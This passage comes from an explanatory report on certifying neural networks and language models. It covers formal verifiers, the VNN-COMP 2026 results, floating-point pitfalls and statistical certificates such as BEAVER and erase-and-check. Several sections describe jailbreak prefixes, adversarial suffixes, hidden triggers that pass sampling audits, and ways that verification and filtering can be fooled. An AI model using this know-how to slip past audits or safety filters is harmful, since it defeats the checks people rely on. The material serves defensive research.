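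*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes explaining a network with a statistical model of its activations, but acknowledges that simple bell curves for each layer aren't rich enough. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a later method for networks of ordinary layers with random weights. It passes averages, variances and more detailed statistics from layer to layer, and estimates the network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. But the method is accurate only on average over possible weights, and training produces weights that are far from random. ARC hopes to handle trained weights by finding the structure that training adds, but says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

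The plan also requires more than the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals anything beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC wants to watch the structure form during training. It also intends to learn from samples which inputs people send. The resulting estimate would measure only how often a model fails on those inputs.

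*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further problem that an explanation aimed at a model's performance may leave out a hidden plan that doesn't affect that performance. A researcher who has since rejoined ARC replied in 2026 that it now has much clearer answers, though not necessarily comforting ones.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks failure could well become apparent within 6 to 12 months. According to the post, nobody can yet solve the much easier problem of working out from the mechanism of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 how often it will solve random mathematics problems from a simple source, so researchers have to run the model and count.

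## Formal verification with the control input inside the verified region

Researchers had to write the proofs about number-sorting transformers by hand, for one kind of network at a time. Formal verifiers apply the same procedure to any network built from operations they support. To use one on a switchable network, an auditor treats the control input c as another uncertain input and asks for a proof that covers every pair (x, c) in a box.

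### Bounds that cover every setting at once

Verifiers usually start with bound propagation, which computes ranges that must contain the network's values, one layer at a time. *Verified SHAP* (2026) lists interval bound propagation among the simplest versions. To add two quantities, this method adds their lower bounds and adds their upper bounds. To multiply by a constant, it multiplies both bounds and swaps them if the constant is negative. To apply a ReLU, it replaces any negative bound with zero.

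The two-unit network computes y = ReLU(x − 10c) + ReLU(−x − 10 + 10c) for x between −5 and 5, and the specification says that y lies between 0 and 5. The interval rules give these ranges:

| Range of c | x − 10c | Unit A | −x − 10 + 10c | Unit B | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −15 to 5 | 0 to 5 | −15 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −10 to 5 | 0 to 5 | −15 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −15 to 0 | 0 | −10 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |

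The bound in the first row is correct but too loose to prove the specification. Unit A reaches 5 only at c = 0 and unit B only at c = 1, but the interval rules add the two outputs as if both units could reach 5 at the same c. Splitting the range of c at 0.5 solves the problem, because unit B is off throughout the lower half and unit A is off throughout the upper half. Together, the last two rows prove the specification for every c from 0 to 1, including untested values.

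The cut doesn't have to be in exactly the right place. If we cut at 0.4, the lower piece passes, but the upper piece gives a bound of 6. Cutting that piece again at 0.7 finishes the proof.

Linear relaxation keeps more information by bounding each unit with straight lines. Suppose a unit's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. On that range, the curve ReLU(z) never rises above the line joining its two endpoints:

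ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Both units in the example have l = −15 and u = 5, so the line is (z + 15)/4. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x − 10c + 15)/4 + (−x − 10 + 10c + 15)/4 = 20/4 = 5.

Here x and c cancel, and the bound is 5 without splitting. The lower bound is 0 because ReLUs never output negative numbers. Linear relaxation succeeds because it keeps track of both units' dependence on the same x and c.

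For deeper networks, methods of this kind carry two linear functions, one for each bound, backwards from the output to the input. The best-known family is CROWN. Several other verifiers use zonotopes, which keep similar information in a different form. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) defines a zonotope as a centre plus fixed multiples of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x = 5e₁ and c = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, so the sums entering the two units are −5 + 5e₁ − 5e₂ and −5 − 5e₁ + 5e₂. Their total is −10 whatever the error terms are.

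Even these methods lose information at every layer of a large network. Albarghouthi says they can make "stupid mistakes" when their bounds are too loose, but he finds that they work well in practice.

### Exact solvers and branch and bound

Exact solvers don't approximate the ReLUs. Mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for problems that combine continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices, gives each uncertain unit a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If a is the unit's output, the constraints are

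a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u·d,  a ≤ z − l(1 − d).

When d = 1, these constraints force a = z, so the unit is on. When d = 0, they force a = 0 and z ≤ 0. The verifier adds the negation of the specification as a constraint, such as y > 5, and runs the solver to search for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the specification holds.

The two-unit network has four cases. If both units are on, then x − 10c ≥ 0 and −x − 10 + 10c ≥ 0. Adding these gives −10 ≥ 0, so this case is impossible. If only A is on, y = x − 10c, which is at most 5 because x is at most 5 and c is at least 0. If only B is on, y = −x − 10 + 10c, which is at most 5 because −x is at most 5 and c is at most 1. If both are off, y = 0.

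Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, is designed to avoid going through all the cases. It first ignores the ReLUs and finds numbers that satisfy the linear constraints. It then repairs units whose outputs don't match what the ReLU would give for their sums, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when it has to repair that unit repeatedly.

The strongest current verifiers combine fast bounds with case-splitting, a method called branch and bound:

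1. Compute bounds for the whole region, and stop if they prove the specification.
2. Look for an input in the region that violates the specification, and stop if there is one.
3. Otherwise split the region, or one unit's on and off cases, and repeat the process on each piece.

If the control input c ranges from 0 to 1.01, branch and bound would prove the specification on most of the region but never on the piece that contains c = 1.01 and x = −5. Running the network at that point gives y = 5.1, which violates the specification.

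The leading example is the verifier α,β-CROWN, named after two sets of numbers it adjusts. ReLU(z) is never below the line αz if α is between 0 and 1, so every such α gives a valid lower bound, and the program searches for the α that makes the final bound tightest. The β values use splits. On the piece where a unit is on, z is at least 0, so subtracting βz from a quantity can't increase it if β is positive. The minimum of the new expression is therefore still a valid lower bound, and a good β makes it tighter. Stopping the search early can loosen the bound but can't make it invalid, at least in exact arithmetic.

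Interval and linear bounds become exact when a region shrinks to a single point, so splitting the region into enough pieces usually decides the question. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

### Why it helps to split on the control input

In the two-unit network, splitting x at 0 would have worked as well as splitting c, but in larger networks the control input is often the better choice. Suppose 1,000 copies of the network share one c but have separate data inputs, and the output is their average. Splitting c at 0.5 still proves that the average stays between 0 and 5, with two pieces. If we split only the data inputs, each at 0, any copy whose input we haven't split still has an interval bound of 10, which raises the bound on the average above 5. We would have to split all 1,000 inputs, which makes 2^1,000 pieces.

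Gates have the same advantage, because one control signal may determine whether a whole group of units affects the output. A mask that is always 0 or 1 gives two cases, each an ordinary network with no switch. For a gradual gate, splitting the control range into short intervals keeps the gate almost constant within each one.

With an expert router, the natural cases are the possible sets of selected experts. Suppose a router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1 and keeps the top two. If the region lets every score vary by 0.3, the second expert scores at least 0.7 and the third at most 0.4, so the first two are always selected and there is only one case to check. If the scores can vary by 0.5, the second and third ranges overlap and the verifier has to check two cases. In each case, the selection condition is a set of inequalities between scores, which the verifier can add to its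 constraints. Tight bounds on the early layers would therefore rule out most of the enormous number of routes through a deep model, but loose bounds would leave too many to check.

Current verifiers have trouble with this kind of switch. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a database tool in which one network selects which of several others handles a request. The benchmark's proposers found this selection inconvenient or impossible for existing verifiers to handle, so they trained a single larger network to replace the whole arrangement. A proof about the replacement doesn't certify the original system. A newer version of the competition's specification format allows several networks in one specification, which may make such systems easier to describe.

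Splitting works best when the control input is a few numbers, since halving the range of each of a hundred numbers gives about 10^30 pieces. A prompt enters a language model as a list of vectors, often with thousands of numbers per token. Tokens are also discrete, so a box that contains the vectors for several tokens also contains many vectors that correspond to no token. A failure found in the box might therefore involve an input that nobody could type.

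### When the weights are uncertain too

Ordinary verification treats the weights as constants. But in a hypernetwork or fast-weight layer, a generated weight w multiplies a signal x, and both depend on the input. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) bounds a product of two uncertain quantities by multiplying their endpoints in all four combinations. For example, if w lies between 0.5 and 2 and x between −1 and 3, the four products are −0.5, 1.5, −2 and 6, so wx lies between −2 and 6.

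This rule is exact for one product but can be very loose for a sum of products. Consider a network that computes

cx + (1 − c)x, with c and x between 0 and 1.

In c·x + (1 − c)·x, each product lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives the sum a range of 0 to 2. But the sum equals x for every c, so it never exceeds 1. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic does not track that the two weights the control input generates, c and 1 − c, always add up to 1.

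Two works on privacy show the same problem for whole networks. *Verification of Neural Networks Local Differential Classification Privacy* (2023) describes a verifier called Sphynx, which represents a set of networks by a single network whose weights are intervals. The paper calls this a "hyper-network", although no other network generates its weights. Sphynx extends a mixed-integer method to prove that small changes to an input don't alter the classification for any weights in the intervals. When a weight w multiplies a value x that can't be negative, wx lies between the lowest weight times x and the highest weight times x, both linear in x. If x can be negative, these bounds swap at zero, so Sphynx has to widen them.

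*Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses the same representation and notes that it introduces an over-approximation error. Suppose one network has weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). The intervals that contain both also contain (1, 1), which belongs to neither. When both inputs are 1, each real network outputs 1, but the interval network allows any output from 0 to 2.

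Relaxing the product itself gives better results. The McCormick relaxation, a standard tool in optimisation, encloses each product between linear functions of both quantities. For c and x between 0 and 1, the inequalities are

cx ≥ 0,  cx ≥ c + x − 1,  cx ≤ c,  cx ≤ x.

Applying the third inequality to both products gives cx + (1 − c)x ≤ c + (1 − c) = 1, so the relaxation recovers the true range of 0 to 1.

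It still doesn't prove that the output equals x. At c = 0.5 and x = 0.5, the inequalities allow each product to be as large as 0.5, so their sum could be 1, although the true sum is 0.5. The largest error for one product is a quarter of the width of c's range times the width of x's range. If we cut the range of c into five equal pieces, each product is off by at most 0.05, and their sum is within 0.1 of x. Splitting on the control input helps with products as well as with ReLUs. A zonotope has a similar difficulty, because it can't store the product of two error terms and normally replaces it with a new, independent error term.

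Attention has the same difficulty in every layer, because the queries, keys and values that it multiplies together all depend on the prompt. An attention head computes cx + (1 − c)x when two tokens have the same value x and receive proportions c and 1 − c of the attention. Linear attention omits the softmax but still contains these products.

There seem to be no published verification results for hypernetworks in the usual sense, where one network generates another's weights. The methods for uncertain weights could be a starting point, but they treat each weight as an independent interval. A useful verifier would have to track how the weights vary together as the control input changes.

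### What verifiers can handle today

The annual verification competition gives the best measure of current limits. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 verifiers on the same kinds of rented computers. Each problem consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit, often of only a minute or two. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six groups of problems show what makes verification hard:

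| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image generators with a control input | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
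| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The image generators come closest to the problem of certifying a switchable network. A generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The distance is a control input, and the verified region includes a small range of distances. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the specification requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved this for 8 regions and disproved it for 12. Each of the eight proofs certifies behaviour across a range of control inputs, but only a small part of the full range. The proofs also depend on the second network's estimate, so they don't show that a person would see the vehicle at the right distance.

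The aircraft system's designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation. In effect, they had already divided the verification problem by control input. To prove one of the first four specifications for the complete system, a verifier proves it for each of the 45 networks. Some of these problems took days when researchers first tried them, but three verifiers now solve all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

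VGG16 is about 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications. These require that small changes to a given photograph don't change its label, and some allow only a single pixel to change. The number of weights is therefore a poorer guide to difficulty than the size of the region and the number of units or products that remain uncertain within it. The safety certificates for controllers must hold for every state the controlled system can be in, which is closer to "every prompt", but these networks have at most a few thousand weights.

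The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. Each specification requires the label to stay the same when every colour value in a small picture changes by up to 1/255. The benchmark leaves out pictures for which a basic method already found a proof, so the result of 123 out of 200 covers only the harder cases. But current language models have many thousands of times more weights, and changing an instruction changes their input much more than these small colour changes do.

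Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but its score is hard to trust. The benchmark's designers had removed pictures with known counterexamples, so another team was unlikely to find a counterexample that would expose a false proof. The designers warn that the test may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the main track.

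Researchers have also worked on verifying transformers outside the competition. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) cites robustness proofs for transformers from work done in 2020, and later attempts to encode attention exactly as a mixed-integer program. For recurrent networks, Ladner and colleagues cite several methods, including one from 2021 that certifies a common recurrent design against specified transformations of its input. The benchmarks they describe include no recurrent network, hypernetwork or expert router, so the competition doesn't measure how well verifiers handle those designs.

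### Whether to trust the verdict

Verifiers can also have bugs. The organisers counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN in the main track and 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. Vibecheck, which finished second, had none, though its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on a language model.

The competition doesn't yet require verifiers to back a verdict of "proved" with a proof that another program could check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until it does, an auditor who accepts such a verdict is usually trusting the verifier rather than relying on a checkable certificate.

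Rounding can undermine even a bug-free verifier's proof, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, whole numbers are exact only up to 2^24, or 16,777,216. The order of additions can therefore change the result:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216.
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1.

Suppose a later layer multiplies this result by 1,000 and uses it to open a gate. The same weights and inputs would then open the gate on one computer and keep it shut on another that adds in a different order. Szász and colleagues (2025) studied this danger, and *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as showing that the order of operations in deployment can fool a verifier. An auditor who verifies the network in one environment therefore can't assume the proof holds in another.

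The competition's organisers run every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment. A counterexample counts against other teams' proofs only if it violates the specification there with no tolerance. The team that proposed it still gets its points if it misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how a particular computer runs the network.

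Some verifiers account for rounding. PyRAT's bounds are, according to its developers, sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. Including rounding widens the bounds, so a verifier can return "unknown" instead of a proof when a specification holds only by a small margin.

### Networks written to be certified

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by certifying networks whose weights a language model had written to follow exact rules. The 15 networks perform tasks such as checking card numbers and finding the shortest route through a maze. Twelve are certified as exact on every input in a stated domain, one of them after a correction. The certificates apply to the 32-bit networks that actually run, and each took about a minute or less to compute.

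The first step is to deal with rounding. If a unit's weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms it adds never total more than 2^24, then 32-bit arithmetic represents every partial sum exactly, whatever the order of addition. The same holds for fractions such as 3/8 if we count in eighths. If every unit passes this check, the deployed network equals the exact one, and a proof about either applies to both. The check isn't valid for computers that use 16-bit arithmetic or certain shortcuts for speed.

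The clearest example of a certified switchable network is a small arithmetic unit with 8,840 weights. It receives two 8-bit numbers and a control input that selects one of five operations, including addition and subtraction. Running the network on all 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 possible inputs took 4.5 seconds. Because of the rounding check, this exhaustive test is a proof for every operation and every pair of numbers, regardless of the order in which the network's additions are performed.

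For larger domains, the proofs exploit structure. The card-number network can receive 10^16 different digit strings, but many lead to the same internal totals, so a program that processes the digits one at a time tracks only 145 states. It finished in 0.1 seconds. A recurrent network that finds genes in DNA has only three reachable states, so checking every transition between them certifies it for sequences of any length. This is a much stronger guarantee than verifiers usually give for trained recurrent networks, which rarely have so few states.

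A network that computes income tax shows how a gate can limit a certificate. The filing status, single or joint, is a control input. A bias of −30 keeps each status's units off unless that status applies, in which case an input of +30 cancels the bias. As in the two-unit network, this works only while the data stay small enough. For incomes up to $2 million, the certificate guarantees a tax within $1.90 of the correct amount. The gate starts to fail at $3,014,600 for joint filers and $3,029,200 for single filers, which no number of tests on ordinary incomes would have revealed.

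The shortest-path network has a similar limit. It passed every test on maps of up to 200 places, but the certificate shows that it is correct only for distances up to 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted where it would first fail, and it failed there. They also made small changes to individual weights and compared proofs with testing. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network inexact, while the certificates were correct for every change.

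These networks are easy to certify because they use small whole numbers and have few active units. None of the certified networks is a transformer, and every task in the suite has an exact rule or a known best answer. The results show that a control input doesn't prevent certification, but not how to certify a network that learned its weights from data.

### Checking a policy in every state it can reach

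A network that acts repeatedly needs a different kind of specification, because a sequence of individually reasonable actions may be dangerous. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Dennis Gross (2026; not the Gross of the compact proofs) had two language models write the weights of small networks that choose actions in simulated environments. A program called Storm then calculated the probability that each network would meet its requirement.

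The method, probabilistic model checking, needs a complete description of the environment, including the probability of each outcome of each action. It starts in the initial state, asks the network for its action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until there are no new states. It then solves equations for the probability of success. Suppose a robot tries to pass through a door, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, causes a collision with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it where it was. If it keeps trying, its probability P of getting through without a collision satisfies

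P = 0.8 + 0.1P,

so P = 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Simulating the robot many times would only estimate this number.

In all 18 runs on three environments, the first network the language model wrote achieved the best probability that any policy could. In one run with a safety requirement to keep a fuel reserve, the language model edited a network to agree with a set of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the edited network no longer met the requirement. The high agreement on individual decisions did not reveal this failure in the overall behaviour, but Storm detected it, and the language model repaired it in one further round.

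An auditor could include a control input by making it part of the state, so that the calculation covers each goal or instruction the controller might receive. Leaving out a value could hide a failure. The language models wrote six networks to carry out two transport jobs, and when Gross tried them on three jobs, only four still completed every job with certainty. The method also has to list every reachable state, so it can't be used on a model that reads arbitrary text, and its result is only as accurate as the description of the environment.

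### The proof needs an exact statement

Tax schedules, collision rules and checksums already have exact definitions, but a definition may be wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a network following an outdated tax schedule would be certified just as readily.

Open-ended language rarely offers such definitions, so researchers have to find substitutes. The competition's sentence classifiers screen messages to chatbots, including questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. To specify that the classifier should recognise a question however someone words it, the benchmark's designers generated variations of the question, converted each into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. Verifiers then had to check whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. One verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled all 1,080 cases, and the classifier failed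 in 662 of them. But a box around some variations may leave out others, and it may contain points that correspond to no sentence. Nobody verified the separate language model that turns the text into numbers, so the proof covers only what happens after that step.

A specification can sometimes compare two runs instead of defining the right answer. Several networks in the competition have to give a larger output for a larger input, and verifiers can prove this without a definition of the correct output for either input. For a language model, a developer might require that adding one of ten listed greetings to a request never changes a refusal into an agreement. This requirement is exact if the developer also defines which outputs count as refusals, but it does not cover whether refusing was right.

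The specification could also use a second network to evaluate the output, as the image generators' specification does. For a language model, the proof would have to cover both networks for every prompt in the control set, and it would certify only that the second network accepts the output.

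## Certificates that hold for a distribution or a limited set of prompts

No verifier can yet prove that a full-size language model meets a useful specification for every prompt it might receive. Researchers have therefore developed weaker certificates that cover prompts from a stated source, the replies to a single prompt, or limited changes to known prompts. Most of these methods run the model without analysing its weights.

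### Bounding a failure rate by sampling

For the simplest certificate, an auditor defines a distribution of prompts, draws n of them independently, runs the model on each and counts the failures. If there are k failures, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is the p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summing from i = 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate is p. C(n, i) counts the ways to choose i prompts from n, and α is the chance of error that the auditor accepts, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence. Statisticians call the result a Clopper–Pearson limit. With no failures, only one term of the sum remains:

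(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 3,000 prompts without a failure, this gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.000998, or about 0.1%. A single failure would raise the limit to 0.16%.

A 0.1% limit on the failure rate allows about 10,000 failures over ten million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in ten million uses, the auditor would need to test about 30 million prompts without seeing a failure.

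The limit applies unchanged to deployment only if users' prompts come from the distribution that the auditor sampled. If no prompt is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in the test, the limit rises to 1%. But an attacker can send the same rare prompt every time, which makes that prompt billions of times more likely than in the test. A model with a two-word trigger would almost certainly pass, and its failure rate on the test distribution would indeed be tiny, but an attacker who knew the trigger could make it fail at will.

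The prompts also have to be independent. If an auditor tests 100 rewordings of each of 30 questions, the result is much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent prompts without a failure, so if a developer tests 14 such models, at least one will pass about half the time.

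### Frameworks that define the distribution

Isha Chaudhary and colleagues at the University of Illinois have built a series of certification methods on the Clopper–Pearson formula. Their main contribution is defining the prompt distributions precisely enough for others to sample from them.

*QuaCer-C* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024), the first in the series, uses questions that test knowledge comprehension. A 2026 version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, builds its questions from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things such as drugs and diseases. A program turns a random part of the graph into a question with supporting text, then adds realistic noise such as synonyms and distracting passages. The certificate bounds the probability that the model correctly answers a question from this distribution. *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge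 Comprehension in LLMs* applies the method to Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models and reports that larger models did better.

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025), Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues introduced LLMCert-B, which tests whether a model treats demographic groups differently. Each test uses a set of prompts that are identical except for the group they mention. The program puts the same random prefix in front of every prompt in the set, and a bias detector compares the replies. The prefix acts as a control input, and it comes from one of three distributions:

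- random tokens, in a sequence of fixed length
- a known jailbreak (text written to get round a model's safety training) with pieces of other jailbreaks inserted and some tokens replaced at random
- a known jailbreak whose token vectors have small random numbers added to them.

An auditor can use the first two distributions on any model they can query, but the third requires the model's token vectors and so works only on open models. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues found that prefixes from the two jailbreak distributions easily bypassed the safety training of leading models, and that larger models weren't consistently fairer. They describe the certificates as covering average behaviour, because none of the distributions is limited to worst-case prefixes.

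Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extended the approach to conversations. They linked harmful questions with similar meanings in a graph and used random paths through it as conversations. The certificate bounds the probability that the model gives at least one catastrophic reply in such a conversation.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such distributions, which ensures that the prompts are independent. In one certificate, Qwen-VL, a model that processes images as well as text, had at most a 10% probability of responding safely to driving scenes with a right turn in the rain.

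Users' prompts rarely follow any of these distributions, so the exact percentages won't carry over to deployment. A high certified failure rate is still useful because it proves that failures are easy to find. A low one is weaker evidence, since an attacker can look for prompts that are rare in the distribution or missing from it.

None of these certificates depends on what the weights look like, but one kind of distribution bound does use the weights, or at least the size of the file that holds them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on n examples and compresses the resulting adapter to b bits, using a code chosen before seeing the examples. A simple bound then holds with probability 1 − δ:

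true error rate ≤ error rate on the training examples + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term adds 5.9 percentage points for an adapter of 1,000 bits, but more than 100 points for an adapter of a million bits, so the bound is useless for the larger adapter. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a more refined bound of this type for models that evaluate other models' outputs. All its bounds for standard LoRA adapters are still vacuous, and it also tests other adapter designs. With bounds of this type, the developer doesn't have to hold back any examples for testing, but the guarantee covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Two adapters with the same file size and training errors get the same bound, even if they would behave differently on a rare prompt.

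### Exploring the possible replies to one prompt

Language models usually pick each token at random according to their output probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A failure rate of 0.1% could therefore mean that one prompt in a thousand always fails, or that every prompt fails once in a thousand tries. An auditor needs the failure probability for each prompt to tell these cases apart.

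*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed limits on this probability. It keeps a tree of the model's possible replies, with the probability of each branch. At each step it takes the most probable branch that it hasn't yet processed. If the branch is an unfinished reply, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If the reply is complete, a program checks whether it meets the specification.

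Suppose BEAVER has found complete, acceptable replies with a total probability of 0.6 and violating ones with a total of 0.25. The remaining 0.15 belongs to branches it hasn't settled. The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore at least 0.6, and at most 0.75 if all of those branches turn out acceptable. These limits are valid whenever BEAVER stops, and running it for longer can only narrow them. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that taking the most probable branch first settles every branch above a chosen probability in the fewest possible runs of the model.

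They tested five open models, with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, on three tasks. One tested whether a model would reveal email addresses from the leaked Enron archive, another whether it would write insecure code, and the third whether it would continue a text with toxic language. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with system prompts designed to cause bad behaviour. The researchers called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable reply was below 90%, and safe otherwise. For toxic language, BEAVER gave these results:

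| Model | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3 30B | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Random sampling with the same computing budget found only 34 risky prompts for the Llama model, because each sample requires a whole reply and a repeated reply adds no information. BEAVER's advantage was much smaller on the insecure code task, where it found about 1.2 times as many risky prompts as sampling.

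The 300 prompts were a random sample, so the Clopper–Pearson formula extends the result to the distribution they came from. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email distribution are risky for each of the five models. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues also combined BEAVER with sampling and found that Qwen3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under hostile prompts.

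A prompt that BEAVER certifies as safe could still produce a toxic reply one time in ten, and a stricter threshold would leave more prompts undecided. The replies were also short, at most 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the others. The number of branches grows quickly with length, so Wadhwa and colleagues leave longer replies to future work.

BEAVER uses the weights only to run the model, but it needs the complete next-token probabilities, which companies rarely offer to outsiders. Its probability bounds apply in deployment if the weights and the whole prompt are the same as in the analysis, the model samples at the standard temperature of 1, and the checking program is reliable. Each turn of a conversation adds to the context, so it changes the prompt.

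A model's own reasoning also adds to the context. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled written reasoning from two models and used BEAVER to bound the probability that an acceptable answer would follow each sample. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed these failures.

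### Certifying changes to a known prompt

Another kind of certificate needs no distribution and covers every prompt within a certain distance of a known one. It came from research on attacks that add nonsense to a harmful request. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may comply if the attacker appends twenty well-chosen tokens, and there are too many possible additions to test them all.

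Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a defence called erase-and-check. It relies on a safety filter, a separate program that labels a prompt harmful or safe, and on a maximum number of tokens to erase, d. For additions at the end of a prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains.
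3. Continue until d tokens are gone.
4. Label the original prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version, and safe otherwise.

Suppose the filter flags a request and an attacker appends three tokens to it. After three erasures, the filter receives the original request and flags it, whatever the three tokens were. The same holds for any addition of up to d tokens.

An attacker could also insert the tokens as a block in the middle, or scatter them through the request. The defence then has to try every place the additions might be, which takes far more checks. For a prompt of 30 tokens, the numbers of versions to check are:

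| Where the added tokens may be | Up to 6 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 | about 1.05 billion |

Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens, using a small, fast filter based on the language model DistilBERT. The time for scattered tokens rose from 0.32 seconds for two to 28 seconds for six. They also tested faster versions that check only some of the erasures. These stopped most of the attacks but carry no guarantee.

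The certified detection rate equals the filter's accuracy on the original harmful requests, so an auditor can measure it without running any attacks. It was 92% on 520 requests with a filter based on Llama 2, and 100% on 120 requests with the DistilBERT filter. Because the perfect score comes from only 120 requests, the DistilBERT filter could still miss up to about 2.5% of similar requests, based on a 95% binomial upper limit.

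Allowing longer additions doesn't lower this rate, but it increases the risk of false alarms. A harmless question such as "How do I kill a frozen program?" might look harmful once the last two words are removed. In tests with d = 20 and additions at the end, the defence still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with DistilBERT.

Erase-and-check guarantees only that the filter will still flag a request it already recognises as harmful after a limited number of tokens are added. An attacker who rewords the request may get past it, because erasing tokens won't recover the original wording. The guarantee also doesn't cover the protected model's reply to any prompt that gets through. A hidden trigger attached to an innocent question would pass, because the filter checks only for harmful requests. The method doesn't inspect the weights of either the filter or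 the protected model. It requires every prompt to go through the filter, so it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

Later work has extended this kind of certificate. Wadhwa and colleagues classify both erase-and-check and the method in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) as statistical certification against changes to a prompt's tokens. They also mention another method for changes to the vectors that represent those tokens.

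*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) bounds the probability that a long conversation stays safe. If each turn is safe with a certified probability of at least 99%, multiplying the probabilities guarantees only an 82% chance that all turns are safe over 20 turns, and 37% over 100. The paper tightens this bound by grouping turns with similar content, bounding the risk within each group and the risk of moving between groups, and assuming the worst possible sequence of groups. In tests on six models, the observed safety was above the certified bounds. This would be true of any correct lower bound, so the result doesn't show how tight these bounds are.

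### Estimating failures too rare to sample

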